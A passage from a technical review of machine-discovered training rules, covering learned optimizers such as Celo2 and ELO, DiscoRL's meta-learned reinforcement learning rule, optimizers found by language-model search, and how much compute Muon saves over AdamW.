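Those tests changed one choice at a time on a 30-million-parameter language model trained on 600 million tokens. They used Celo2-base, a simpler version of Celo2 that applies the learned rule to every weight and omits orthogonalization.

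| Version of Celo2-base | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard | 3.812 |
| Starting weights not rescaled during meta-training | 4.417 |
| 4 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 4.128 |
| 32 hidden units per layer instead of 8 | 3.869 |
| Output not normalized | 3.961 |
| Output normalized only after meta-training | 3.992 |
| Separate magnitude output restored | 3.900 |
| Fading rate of 0.999 instead of 0.95 | 3.893 |

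Randomly rescaling the starting weights made the largest difference, and it adds no computation when the optimizer is used. Normalization helped only when it was present during meta-training, so the network has to learn with it. A larger network did slightly worse. With only four tiny tasks to learn from, it may have used the extra capacity to fit details that don't transfer.

### How much of Celo2's success is learned?

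The cleanest evidence comes from a comparison of Celo2 with Muon on a language model with 124 million parameters. Moudgil and colleagues made the two optimizers differ only in the matrix they orthogonalize, which is the momentum in Muon and the learned network's output in Celo2. The final loss was 3.3559 for Celo2 and 3.3564 for Muon, a gap too small to mean much without repeated runs. This version of Celo2 scaled its matrix updates by a factor of 0.2, taken from the Muon variant used for the Kimi models. Without that factor, Celo2 finished at 3.3679, behind Muon.

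Celo2 had a lower loss for most of the run, but by the end its learned directions worked about as well as plain momentum. Most of its final performance on this model therefore probably comes from hand-designed parts, mainly orthogonalization, AdamW for the remaining weights, and the learning-rate schedule.

The learned part is still useful. Celo2-base trained the same model stably without orthogonalization or AdamW, although to a higher loss. Adding orthogonalization after meta-training helped, and including it during meta-training helped more, so the network can adapt to hand-designed components. It's also surprising that a rule meta-trained on thumbnail images ties with Muon on text. Moudgil and colleagues suggest that meta-training on language tasks could improve the rule further, but they have not tried it.

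Matching Muon's performance is not enough to justify switching to Celo2, because Celo2 needs more memory. It stores four running averages per weight, while Muon stores one for each weight it updates. At four bytes per average, a model with 375 billion weights would need about 6 terabytes for Celo2's averages, compared with 1.5 terabytes for Muon's. Celo2 takes about 1.3 times as long to run as Adam, but the extra time comes from orthogonalization, which Muon also needs.

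### What does leaving the step size to the user cost?

VeLO's learned step sizes differed between matrices by up to a factor of a million. They also rose at the start of a run and shrank toward the end, though no one had built in such a schedule. Celo2 has neither feature. It makes changes of the same typical size to every matrix it updates, and the user has to find the right learning rate.

In Moudgil and colleagues' experiments, Celo2's best learning rate fell by a factor of 23, from 0.000464 at 30 million parameters to 0.00002 at 1.3 billion. AdamW's fell by a factor of about 100, so Celo2 is no harder to tune. But an engineer who can do only one large run still has to extrapolate the learning rate from small runs, as the K2 Team did with AdamW.

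Choi and colleagues compared the optimizers on 12 small language, image and graph tasks, without tuning them for each task. On average, VeLO did 4.5% better than Adam at its default settings, and Celo2 did 6.0% worse. The comparison puts Celo2 at a disadvantage, because it is meant to be tuned. Large developers tune their optimizers anyway, so this requirement would matter little to them. It matters more to someone who trains many small models and wants an optimizer that works without tuning, which was much of VeLO's appeal.

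### ELO and longer training runs

Huang, Thérien and colleagues tried to improve the meta-training instead of the optimizer. Their method, ELO, addresses a waste of compute in the usual procedure, which starts every unroll from random weights. Meta-training therefore keeps repeating the first few hundred steps long after the rule handles them well, and it rarely reaches the late steps where rules tend to fail.

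ELO saves the state of a training run at the point where its loss was lowest, just before it stalled or diverged. The next unroll starts from this saved state with probability 0.8, and otherwise from new random weights, so unrolls of up to 2,000 steps can join into much longer runs. Meta-training reached step 5,153 when Huang and colleagues set the probability to 0.1, and step 91,221 when they set it to 0.9.

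On its own this resume buffer made meta-training unstable, because a rule that had barely learned anything kept facing the hardest situations. Huang and colleagues therefore had the learned optimizer start by imitating an expert, a hand-designed optimizer. At each step both rules propose an update, $\Delta^E$ from the expert and $\Delta^O$ from the learned optimizer, and the network being trained follows a mixture of the two:

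$$\theta_{n+1} = \theta_n - (1-\alpha)\,\Delta^E_n - \alpha\,\Delta^O_n$$

The quantity that meta-training minimizes is a similar mixture:

$$L^{\text{meta}}_n = (1-\alpha)\Big[0.7\,\big(1-\cos(\Delta^E_n,\Delta^O_n)\big) + 0.3\,\big|\,\|\Delta^E_n\|-\|\Delta^O_n\|\,\big|\Big] + \alpha\,L_n$$

The first term in the square brackets is zero when the two updates point the same way, and the second is zero when they have the same length. The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 worked best in tuning, so copying the expert's direction seems to matter more than copying its step length. During meta-training, $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1. At first the learned optimizer is trained only to copy the expert. By the end it is trained only on the loss $L_n$, which leaves it free to find better updates than the expert's.

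ELO improved the plain per-weight network the most. An image transformer trained with that network reached 32.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification benchmark, after ordinary meta-training and 75.2% after ELO, compared with 74.0% for AdamW. ELO raised Celo2's result from 75.9% to 76.4%. Each figure is for the optimizer's best level of data augmentation (random distortion of the training images), and the learned optimizers needed more augmentation than AdamW did.

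For language models, Muon was the best expert for Celo2 to start by copying. The resulting ELO version finished with a lower loss than Muon at 30 million and 124 million parameters. At 1.3 billion parameters and about 10 billion tokens, Muon had the lowest loss, although the ELO version still did better than AdamW and the original Celo2. Huang and colleagues report these results as curves, without final figures, so it is hard to tell how large either lead was.

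This ordering makes it less likely that learned optimizers could be a paradigm shift, which would require an advantage that grows with compute. Here the advantage disappears somewhere between 124 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Three model sizes are weak evidence, and weight decay was tuned only at 124 million parameters. But Huang and colleagues also observe that their optimizers carry over to other model sizes less well than strong hand-designed ones. They could not afford larger-scale meta-training but think it would help, perhaps together with scaling rules like μP. VeLO is some evidence against relying on scale alone, though its design was older and lacked the normalization that made Celo2 stable.

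### Recombining past gradients

The optimizer that Choi and colleagues published in October 2026 uses its learned network differently, to combine stored averages of past gradients. Each average covers a separate period: the latest step, the two before it, the four before those, and so on. Six averages cover 63 steps. For each group of up to 256 weights, a network with 37,389 parameters sets each average's share of the update and the size of the whole update, so the step size is again learned. Predicting a few numbers per group is meant to take less compute than running a network for every weight.

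Meta-training took 0.87 GPU-hours on four networks with fewer than 10,000 weights each. On an image transformer, with the overall scale held fixed, all three runs with learned shares finished, and all three with equal shares diverged.

The evidence for larger models is weak. With Adam handling the token tables, the learned optimizer reached a loss of 3.46 on a 4-million-parameter model that fills in missing words, compared with 3.64 for a tuned Adam. On a 7-million-parameter model that predicts the next token, it was slightly behind the tuned Adam, with a loss of 4.280 compared with 4.270. Choi and colleagues also report that the learned optimizer matched Adam on a 110-million-parameter model that fills in missing words. But both optimizers ended at a loss of 7.41, more than twice that of the far smaller model, so neither had trained the model properly, and the tie is little evidence of how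 the learned optimizer performs at scale.

### Speed and adoption

Janson and colleagues write that VeLO is "seldom used". This is partly because the best learned optimizers were slow and were written for JAX, a programming framework with far fewer users than PyTorch. Their code was also hard to separate from the code for meta-training. PyLO is a PyTorch library that lets users switch to VeLO or μLO with a few lines of code.

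Much of the slowness came from moving data, since ordinary code writes dozens of input values per weight to the GPU's main memory and reads them back. PyLO keeps these values in the GPU's fastest memory and recomputes them when needed. For the 355-million-parameter language model, this cut the per-weight network's time per training step from 2.87 seconds to 0.32. Adam's update took 0.02 seconds, and computing the gradient took 0.59. Those timings are for one GPU and a batch of only four text sequences, so they overstate the overhead in a large run. When Janson and colleagues split the optimizer's work across four GPUs on a smaller model, a full training step took 9% longer with the per-weight network than with Adam, and 13% longer with VeLO. Speed is therefore no longer a strong reason to avoid learned optimizers in large runs.

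The published training recipes of large open models such as K2-Horizon and DeepSeek-V4 still use hand-designed optimizers. Closed laboratories rarely disclose their optimizers, so some may use learned ones privately. But since Muon performs better at 1.3 billion parameters, a developer planning a run hundreds of times larger has little reason to risk using a learned optimizer.

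## Can machines discover training rules by other means?

Language models have searched for optimizers in the form of short programs that people can read, and have written some that slightly outperform Muon in small tests. Google DeepMind has meta-trained a reinforcement learning rule that beats human-designed ones on Atari games. This rule is a neural network that computes what an agent should learn from its experience, while an ordinary optimizer such as Adam makes the weight changes.

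### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In pretraining, the text provides the right answer at every position, so the loss is settled and mainly the optimizer can change. An agent playing a game receives only rewards, often long after the actions that earned them, and someone has to choose how to turn those rewards into a loss. Most rules rely on a value, a prediction of the reward still to come. DQN, a standard rule from 2015, trains the value of the current situation toward the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next situation. With a discount of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 that is ten steps away gives a value of about 0.35.

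In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Junhyuk Oh, Matteo Hessel and colleagues (2020) looked for an alternative to concepts such as value functions, using a method called Learned Policy Gradient. Each agent outputs its action probabilities and a vector $y$ with no preassigned meaning. An LSTM reads 20 steps of play from last to first and computes a target for each output. The target for $y$ at one step can depend on $y$ at the next, so information about a later reward can pass back to earlier steps, as it does in DQN. Meta-training took about 10 billion steps of play on simple tasks such as grid worlds. The learned rule could then train agents on Atari games.

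DiscoRL is a much larger system of the same kind, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) described in *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a paper in Nature. A meta-network $m_\phi$ reads a stretch of an agent's play, including its actions, rewards and predictions, and computes the targets:

$$(\hat\pi,\hat y)=m_\phi(\text{recent play}),\qquad \ell(\theta)=D(\hat\pi,\pi_\theta)+D(\hat y,y_\theta)$$

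Here $\pi_\theta$ is the action probabilities of an agent with weights $\theta$, $y_\theta$ is its predictions, and $D$ measures the distance between a target and an output. This simplified loss leaves out some ordinary predictions the agent also makes, such as the value of an action. The optimizer changes $\theta$ to lower $\ell$. At the start of meta-training, $\phi$ is random, so the targets are random and the agent learns nothing useful.

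Improving $\phi$ requires knowing how the targets affect later reward. If $\theta'$ is the agent's weights after it has trained on the targets, and $J$ is the reward it then earns, the chain rule gives the meta-gradient:

$$\frac{dJ}{d\phi}=\left(\frac{\partial\theta'}{\partial\phi}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta'}$$

The right-hand factor describes which weight changes would raise the reward, and the program estimates it from further play. The other factor describes how different targets would have changed the weights, and the program computes it by differentiating through the agent's updates. This direct method breaks down over long unrolls, so researchers usually cut the unrolls short and accept some bias, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

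DiscoRL trains hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own game and all sharing $\phi$, because a rule learned from one agent might suit only that agent's game or stage of learning. A new agent replaces each one after 20 to 200 million steps, so the population includes agents at early and late stages of learning. After meta-training, the rule can train new agents in other games.

The meta-network also has a memory that persists from one update of an agent to the next. To find out what it does, Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, reset the memory to zero after every update while agents learned Catch, a simple game with a falling ball and a paddle. The rule with intact memory coped with rewards from a thousandth to a thousand times their normal size, but the rule with resets failed when rewards were smaller than normal. The memory apparently helps the rule adjust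 to the scale of the rewards, which designers of ordinary rules often handle with explicit normalization.

### How good is DiscoRL?

Oh and colleagues first meta-trained a rule, Disco57, on the 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. New agents trained with Disco57 scored 13.86 on those games, higher than agents trained with earlier human-designed rules. The score averages the middle half of the results, on a scale where random play gets 0 and a human player gets 1.

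Meta-training had used the same games, so other benchmarks are a better test of generality. Disco57 also worked well on ProcGen (games with randomly generated levels), Crafter (a survival game) and NetHack (a dungeon game), with results that Oh and colleagues describe as better than the state of the art or competitive with it. They then added ProcGen and a set of three-dimensional tasks to the meta-training games, which produced a stronger rule, Disco103. In general, the discovered rules improved as the games became more numerous, varied and complex. DiscoRL also trained agents with many more parameters than those used in its meta-training, a kind of transfer that VeLO failed to achieve.

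In Disco57, the predictions without a preset meaning tracked large rewards in the fairly near future. They also tracked how undecided the agent would later be between its actions, which an ordinary value estimate does not include and human designers might not have thought to predict.

The discovery took a lot of compute for academic research but little for a large laboratory. Disco103 used 2,048 TPU cores for 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026). Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per game, as many as three ordinary agents use in full training runs of 200 million steps each.

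Disco103 did less well in later tests on small tasks. Gaspard trained agents with Disco103 and with DQN on two control tasks and four Atari games, and Disco103 had the higher average on only two of the six. On Breakout it scored 1.6 against DQN's 9.2. These agents were tiny networks that read the game's memory instead of its screen, and they trained for 4 million steps. DiscoRL's own agents learned from images with much larger networks and far more experience, so Gaspard's results don't contradict the Nature paper. But they suggest that Disco103 is not a good default for every reinforcement learning problem.

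In a test by Luo, most of Disco103's apparent advantage over DQN came from how long each agent kept outdated experience. After the controls in Catch were suddenly reversed, Disco103 recovered faster and its average score was 0.52 higher, but the two agents stored different amounts of past play to train on. With equal storage, DQN was ahead by 0.09, and emptying its storage at the switch increased that lead to 0.32.

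Disco103 seems to need little tuning. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) reports a 432-run search over learning rates and exploration settings on two multi-agent tasks. Tuning raised Disco103's learning curve by 0.001 on one task and 0.016 on the other, both within the noise, but raised that of MAPPO, a human-designed rule, by 0.062 and 0.121.

All of these experiments use games or simple control tasks. Reinforcement learning for language models differs because the agent starts with extensive knowledge and often gets a single score for a long piece of text. DiscoRL might still help there, but success on Atari is weak evidence that it would.

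### Lion and the search for formulas

A search program can also build an optimizer out of ordinary mathematical operations. The best-known result is Lion, which Chen, Liang and colleagues published in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023). Their program kept a population of short optimizer programs, changed them at random and retained those that trained small networks well. Lion's rule is

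$$c_t=\beta_1m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\eta\,\big(\mathrm{sign}(c_t)+\lambda\theta_t\big),\qquad m_t=\beta_2m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t$$

The sign function returns 1 for a positive number and −1 for a negative one, so apart from weight decay, Lion moves every weight by exactly $\eta$ at each step, whatever the size of its gradient. Adam does this only at its first step. Lion has two fading rates because it uses one mixture of old and new gradients to choose the direction and stores another for the next step. It keeps one running average per weight, where Adam keeps two.

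The formula is short, but finding it took a lot of trial and error. Goldie and colleagues note that a single search evaluated about 30,000 candidate programs, even though it started from human-designed optimizers. Testing a candidate on image classification is fairly quick, but in reinforcement learning each test requires a whole training run in a simulated environment. Goldie and colleagues left this kind of search out of their experiments because it takes so much computation.

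Lion did not replace AdamW for training language models. In a comparison on a 1.1-billion-parameter model in *OPTScientist* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Lion finished behind AdamW and far behind Muon. The study used language models to search for a better optimizer.

### Optimizers written by language models

A language model trained on research about optimizers can propose sensible changes, so it needs far fewer trials than random mutation. OPTScientist divides the work among four roles. One proposes a hypothesis, another turns it into candidate programs, a third compiles and tests them, and a fourth scores the results and chooses what to pursue. OPTScientist writes candidates in a small special-purpose language instead of Python, so the compiler can reject invalid ones before any training starts.

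The best optimizer it found, RS-MR, is a modified Muon. Leaving out weight decay, one step for a weight matrix is

$$M_t=\beta M_{t-1}+(1-\beta)G_t,\qquad O_t=\mathrm{orth}\big(\mathrm{rownorm}(M_t)\big)$$

$$W_{t+1}=W_t-\frac{\eta}{\alpha_t}\,(s_t\odot a_t)\odot O_t$$

"Rownorm" evens out the sizes of the rows before orthogonalization, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Each block of the matrix has its own gates, $s_t$ and $a_t$, with values between 0 and 1. The gate $a_t$ is close to 1 where the proposed update agrees with the current gradient, 0.5 where the two are unrelated, and about 0.001 where they point in opposite directions. The gate $s_t$ depends on a similar measure of agreement between momentum and gradient, averaged over recent steps. The damping factor $\alpha_t$ stays between 1.15 and 1.3 before clipping, so it does little more than lower the learning rate.

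On the 1.1-billion-parameter model, RS-MR reached a validation loss of 0.7984 bits per byte, compared with 0.8029 for Muon. RS-MR was ahead at all 12 checkpoints and used only 0.4% more optimizer memory. Its final loss was 0.57% lower, a reduction that would otherwise take roughly 11% more compute, based on the exponent of 0.054 from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

Even that estimate may be too high. Li and colleagues chose RS-MR over other candidates because it did best on this benchmark, which tends to inflate the winner's margin. The gates also shrink the update, so some of the gain could come from a smaller effective step that Muon might match with a lower learning rate. The run used only about three tokens per parameter, while twenty is a common ratio. The same conversion would make Muon's lead over AdamW equivalent to using eight times the compute. That is much more than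 the doubling usually cited, which suggests either that AdamW was poorly tuned or that such a short run exaggerates differences between optimizers.

General coding agents can do similar work without a special language. In *The Agentic Researcher*, Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) gave one an existing codebase and several GPUs, and asked it whether Muon would do better if it used as much memory as AdamW. The agent worked for more than 20 hours without human help and ran over 40 experiments on a 124-million-parameter language model, changing one thing at a time.

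Its best version had about 5% lower perplexity than Muon and 8% lower than AdamW. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so a 5% reduction means the loss was about 0.05 lower. Around 2 of the 5 percentage points came from weight decay, a standard technique that the codebase's version of Muon lacked. The other 3 came from normalizing the momentum before orthogonalizing it. The agent also found a version that kept nearly all of the gain without the extra memory.

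The agent then searched the literature, found three recent papers that also added normalization to Muon, and implemented two of their methods for comparison. Zimmer and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the agent's version is new, and they tested only one architecture and one dataset. Still, the research was competent, and the result would have been useful to an engineer working with the same codebase.

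Such searches cost little apart from the training runs. *CliffSearch* (Mroueh, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) evolved optimizers and other components on a small language model, with eight candidates per generation for three generations. A reviewing agent checked each candidate for correctness and originality, and only those that passed both checks and beat the generation's median could become parents. Using Claude Opus 4.6 for all the agents cost less than about $10 per search.

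Each trial takes more compute in reinforcement learning. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to lead a search for reinforcement learning algorithms, evaluates its candidates in about 87 GPU-hours, a fifteenth of the estimate for testing them all in full. Google DeepMind has used its program-writing system AlphaEvolve to find algorithms for games with hidden information. *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs* reports that one of these, a new variant of an established method, outperforms leading alternatives. This shows that the approach works on a serious problem, though computing strategies for such games has little in common with pretraining.

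These searches tend to produce training rules that resemble the ones researchers already use. RS-MR and the agent's optimizer are both Muon with normalization added. *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that its evolved algorithms recombine known mechanisms and contain no fundamentally new form of update.

### Comparing the approaches

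Goldie and colleagues compared several ways of discovering rules for reinforcement learning. They meta-trained neural rules, copied those rules into other networks or into formulas, and had a language model propose code. They tested the resulting rules on the tasks used for discovery and on new ones.

| Approach | Trial runs needed | Discovery time | Speed in use | Readability | Handles many inputs and long runs |
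|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-trained neural rule | Many | Slow | Slow | Bad | Best |
| Neural rule copied into a network of the same size | No extra | Slow | Slow | Bad | Good |
| Neural rule copied into a formula | No extra | Medium to slow | Fast | Medium | Bad |
| Code proposed by a language model | Few | Fast | Fast | Good | Medium |

The best approach depended on the kind of rule. When the task was to improve one part of PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model's versions did worst on the tasks used for discovery and best on new ones. They were close to the original PPO, which already works on many tasks. For a simple optimizer that used only weights, gradients and momentum, the language model's versions did best on both discovery and new tasks.

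The language model failed badly on an optimizer with more unusual inputs, such as how inactive each unit of the network had become. Many of its programs produced errors, and it could not make good use of the extra information. In a later experiment that started from Adam, its best optimizer did well on new tasks, but it was almost the same as Adam and had a learning rate tuned for each task. The neural rules had no such tuning. Goldie and colleagues could not use the language model for Learned Policy Gradient, because there was no known algorithm of that form to start from.

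These results come from one meta-training run per rule and from o3-mini, an early 2025 model that is far weaker than current ones. A newer model would probably make fewer coding errors and use the inputs better. It may also depend less on being given a starting point if it can design one itself.

### Do rules found on small tasks work on large ones?

A single formula can fit few details of particular tasks, but a search that tries thousands of formulas can still pick one that happens to suit its training tasks. OPTScientist guards against this by testing promising candidates on progressively larger models. RS-MR came first only in the longer test, so choosing by the short, low-compute tests alone would have selected a different optimizer.

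Language models can also overfit in a more familiar way, by tuning settings. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates algorithm-discovery tasks with hidden test problems, includes prompts that an automated system wrote to guide language-model agents. The prompt it wrote from a single task includes a request for an algorithm that generalizes, but its main recommendations are to make the network 128 to 192 units wide and to keep an exploration setting between 0.015 and 0.025. Those values are unlikely to be right for very different problems.

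For meta-trained rules, the choice of tasks seems to matter most. Gaspard tried to replace human-designed games with games generated from random neural networks. The agent in each game gets a reward at every step, partly for following a fixed random strategy and partly for reaching states that another random network scores highly. After meta-training on 16 such games, the rule closed 96% of the gap between random play and DQN on four new games of the same kind. On each of six human-designed tasks, it did better than an untrained rule but worse than DQN.

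One of those tasks was Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a jointed pendulum to build up momentum before it can reach the goal. The random games reward every step and end after 128 steps, so they may offer little practice with delayed success. Gaspard also used less than a hundredth of the experience that went into Disco57, and more meta-training might have helped. DiscoRL improved with more varied games, and Celo2 succeeded on text after meta-training on images with randomly rescaled starting weights. These results also suggest that size alone is less of an obstacle than a kind of difficulty that the small tasks never contained.

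Optimizers are also hard to compare, because small differences in tuning can change results as much as a better optimizer does. For example, the Muon baseline lacked weight decay, which was noticed only because the agent tested each change separately. Ranganath warns that reported advantages over AdamW may shrink with fairer tuning or larger models.

### Do AI researchers make meta-training unnecessary?

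Machines can probably discover pretraining optimizers by means other than meta-training. On models of about 124 million parameters, the agent's normalization lowered Muon's loss by about 0.03, while Celo2 only tied with Muon. This comparison is rough because the baselines differed, but the agent needed no meta-training and wrote an ordinary program that engineers can inspect, modify and combine with later published improvements. Celo2 has to be meta-trained again to adapt fully to a new component.

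The case is weaker for reinforcement learning. DiscoRL's rule depends on hundreds of predictions that have no preset meaning, and gradients adjust all of the meta-network's weights together. Such a rule would be hard to write as readable code, and proposing programs one at a time is a poor way to search for it. An AI research agent could still choose and run meta-training, selecting the games and fixing failures along the way. It would then replace the people who design meta-training, but not the method. A fair test would give an agent the games and compute that produced Disco103 and let it use any method.

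RS-MR and the agent's optimizer were each compared with Muon at only one model size, so nobody knows whether their advantage grows, stays the same or disappears with more compute. Agents could run the larger comparisons, but they would need as much compute as a human team.

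## How much compute does a better optimizer save?

Muon, the best-tested replacement for AdamW, trains a language model to the same loss with about 50% to 90% of the compute, which is a compute multiplier of about 1.1 to 2. Measurements vary because the multiplier also depends on tuning, batch size, architecture and data. No experiment has yet shown that an optimizer gives language models a better scaling exponent than AdamW does.

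### Reading a multiplier off two curves

To measure a multiplier, researchers train a series of models with AdamW and fit the curve $L = E + B\,C^{-a}$ to their losses. If the new optimizer reaches a loss $L^*$ with compute $C_{\text{new}}$, the curve gives the compute that AdamW would have needed, and the multiplier $k$ is the ratio:

$$C_{\text{AdamW}} = \left(\frac{B}{L^*-E}\right)^{1/a}, \qquad k = \frac{C_{\text{AdamW}}}{C_{\text{new}}}$$

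Suppose $a = 0.05$, the floor $E$ is 1.7 and AdamW reaches a loss of 2.7, so the reducible part of the loss is 1. Doubling the compute multiplies the reducible part by $2^{-0.05}$, or 0.966, which lowers the loss to 2.666. An optimizer that reaches 2.666 with the original compute therefore has a multiplier of 2. The curve is so flat that a small error in the loss changes the multiplier a lot. If the new optimizer's loss were 2.676 instead, its multiplier would be only 1.6.

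A multiplier can also be expressed as time. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute used to train frontier models was growing by a factor of four to five per year. At that rate, compute doubles every five to six months, and a multiplier of 1.1 equals three to four weeks of growth.

### How weak tuning inflates the multiplier

Comparing a new optimizer with a badly tuned AdamW can greatly exaggerate how much compute it saves. Many papers took their AdamW settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A new optimizer that is no better than well-tuned AdamW could therefore appear to double efficiency when compared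 with the original recipe.

Giving both optimizers the same settings isn't fair either. In the same experiments, the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Comparisons partway through a run can also mislead, because loss curves sometimes cross as the learning rate decays.

Xin (2026), in *Tune the Baseline First*, shows how large the tuning effect can be. Xin compared ordinary Muon with Apte's version, in which weight decay weakens as the learning rate falls. On a model with 1.9 million active parameters, Apte's version had a multiplier of 1.52 when the two shared settings and 1.03 after Xin tuned both. The shared settings made the decay several times too strong for both, and Apte's version suffered less because it applies less decay in total. The advantage that remained after tuning, measured in loss, was about 40% larger at 15 million active parameters. However, Xin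 ran the larger models only once per setting, and some of the best settings lay outside the range tried.

### Muon's gains over AdamW

The claim that Muon doubles efficiency comes from Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models. In *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) trained models of 399 million to 1.5 billion parameters and found that Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's compute. They searched for good AdamW settings and reused them for Muon, so an untuned baseline is not an obvious explanation for the result. They had to add weight decay to Muon, because without it the weights grew too large in long runs and the advantage faded.

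Wen and colleagues found a much smaller multiplier. They compared eleven optimizers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, trained on one to eight times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimizer one setting at a time until no change lowered the loss by more than 0.003. The fastest optimizers all treated weights as matrices, as Muon does. Their multipliers fell from about 1.4 at the smallest size to 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon had a lower loss than AdamW but did no better on standard benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. A curve fitted to 16 of the runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

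The full search required too much compute at 1.2 billion parameters, so Wen and colleagues extrapolated the settings from smaller models. They checked the extrapolation with a full search for AdamW, but apparently not for Muon, so poor tuning could explain some of Muon's decline.

Model size can't explain why the two studies disagree, since both went up to similar sizes. An experiment by Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, suggests that the rest of the recipe matters. They fitted a law with separate terms for the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

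$$L = \frac{A}{(\rho_N N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(\rho_D D)^{\beta}} + E$$

All optimizers share the constants $A$, $B$, $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, but each has its own factors $\rho_N$ and $\rho_D$, which are both 1 for AdamW. An optimizer with $\rho_D = 2$ gets as much from each token as AdamW gets from two. Training compute is roughly proportional to $N \times D$, so the compute multiplier is $\rho_N \rho_D$. Muon's factors were 0.96 and 2.08 with one architecture and dataset, a multiplier of about 2.0, and 1.02 and 1.41 with another, a multiplier of about 1.4. The results differed even though the same team ran both with the same tuning procedure. That procedure tuned the learning rate at every model size but the other settings only at 50 million parameters, which may have favored one optimizer at larger sizes.

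Incorrectly scaled settings might also explain why Muon's advantage shrinks in some studies. According to Volkova and colleagues' summary of *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025), the gains of optimizers like Muon can disappear if researchers adjust the learning rate and weight decay incorrectly as models grow.

A 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers supports both the small gain and the idea that it can be improved. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, again found a gain of about 10% for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters, this time with a different architecture. They then replaced weight decay with a method called Hyperball, which keeps the overall size of each weight matrix constant:

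$$W_{t+1} = R\cdot\mathrm{norm}\big(W_t - \eta_t R\cdot\mathrm{norm}(u_t)\big)$$

Here $u_t$ is the update that Muon or another optimizer computes, "norm" rescales a matrix to length 1 (the length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries), and $R$ is the matrix's length at the start of training. Many weight matrices feed into or follow normalization steps that largely cancel the effect of their length, so mainly their direction matters. The longer such a matrix is, the less a given update changes its direction. Weight decay affects this change indirectly, by controlling the matrix's length, while Hyperball sets it directly through $\eta_t$.

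Muon with Hyperball had a multiplier of 1.2 to 1.3 at 1.2 billion parameters, and its advantage grew with longer training. The best learning rate varied by a factor of only about 1.4 across model widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the versions with weight decay. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand.

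All these multipliers come from models far smaller than those that leading laboratories train. In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested Muon at NVIDIA on a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active per token, trained on 3 trillion tokens. Muon reached a lower training loss than AdamW with the same batch size of 25 million tokens. On a 72-billion-parameter model trained on 1 trillion tokens, Muon finished with a lower loss than AdamW even with batches twice as large. Muon scored higher on coding benchmarks, with an average of 63.5 against 59.0, but lower on mathematics, with 80.8 against 84.0.

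Khona and colleagues did not convert their results into a compute multiplier, and they matched the typical size of the two optimizers' updates instead of tuning each learning rate. Still, the results are evidence against the prediction that Muon's advantage vanishes at 7 billion parameters. Batch size may be the reason, because AdamW got worse with very large batches while Muon still performed well. Wen and colleagues' 2025 experiments used batches of roughly a million tokens or less, at least in the settings they describe in detail. K2-Horizon's batches were about 34 million tokens, and at that size Muon's advantage could be larger than 10%. Large batches also let a developer spread each step over more chips and finish sooner, and a compute multiplier does not measure that time saving.

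### Steps saved and time saved

Muon does more work per step than AdamW, so a run that needs fewer tokens doesn't always finish earlier. For a square weight matrix with $n$ rows and a batch of $b$ tokens, computing the gradient takes about $6n^2b$ operations. Each round of Newton–Schulz takes three matrix multiplications, or about $6n^3$ operations, regardless of the batch. With $T$ rounds, the extra work as a fraction of the gradient computation is

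$$\frac{6Tn^3}{6n^2b} = \frac{Tn}{b}$$

For Meta's Llama 3 405B, with $n = 16{,}384$ and batches of 16 million tokens, five rounds would add about 0.5% to the training compute. *Dion* (2025) gives the same theoretical figure but notes that the real overhead is higher, because existing programs repeat some of the work on several chips. In NVIDIA's tests on 256 GPUs, switching from AdamW to Muon slowed the rest of Kimi K2's training by about 2%. The slowdown for a 30-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs was about 4%.

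Muon's overhead is much higher with small batches. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models on one GPU with batches of 4,096 tokens. With equal data, Muon had a lower test loss than AdamW in every paired run. But its update took 56% to 63% of the training time, compared with about 9% for AdamW's, and AdamW was ahead when training time was equal. The formula gives at most 47% extra work for the larger model, but the measured overhead was higher, probably because small matrices make poor use of a GPU.

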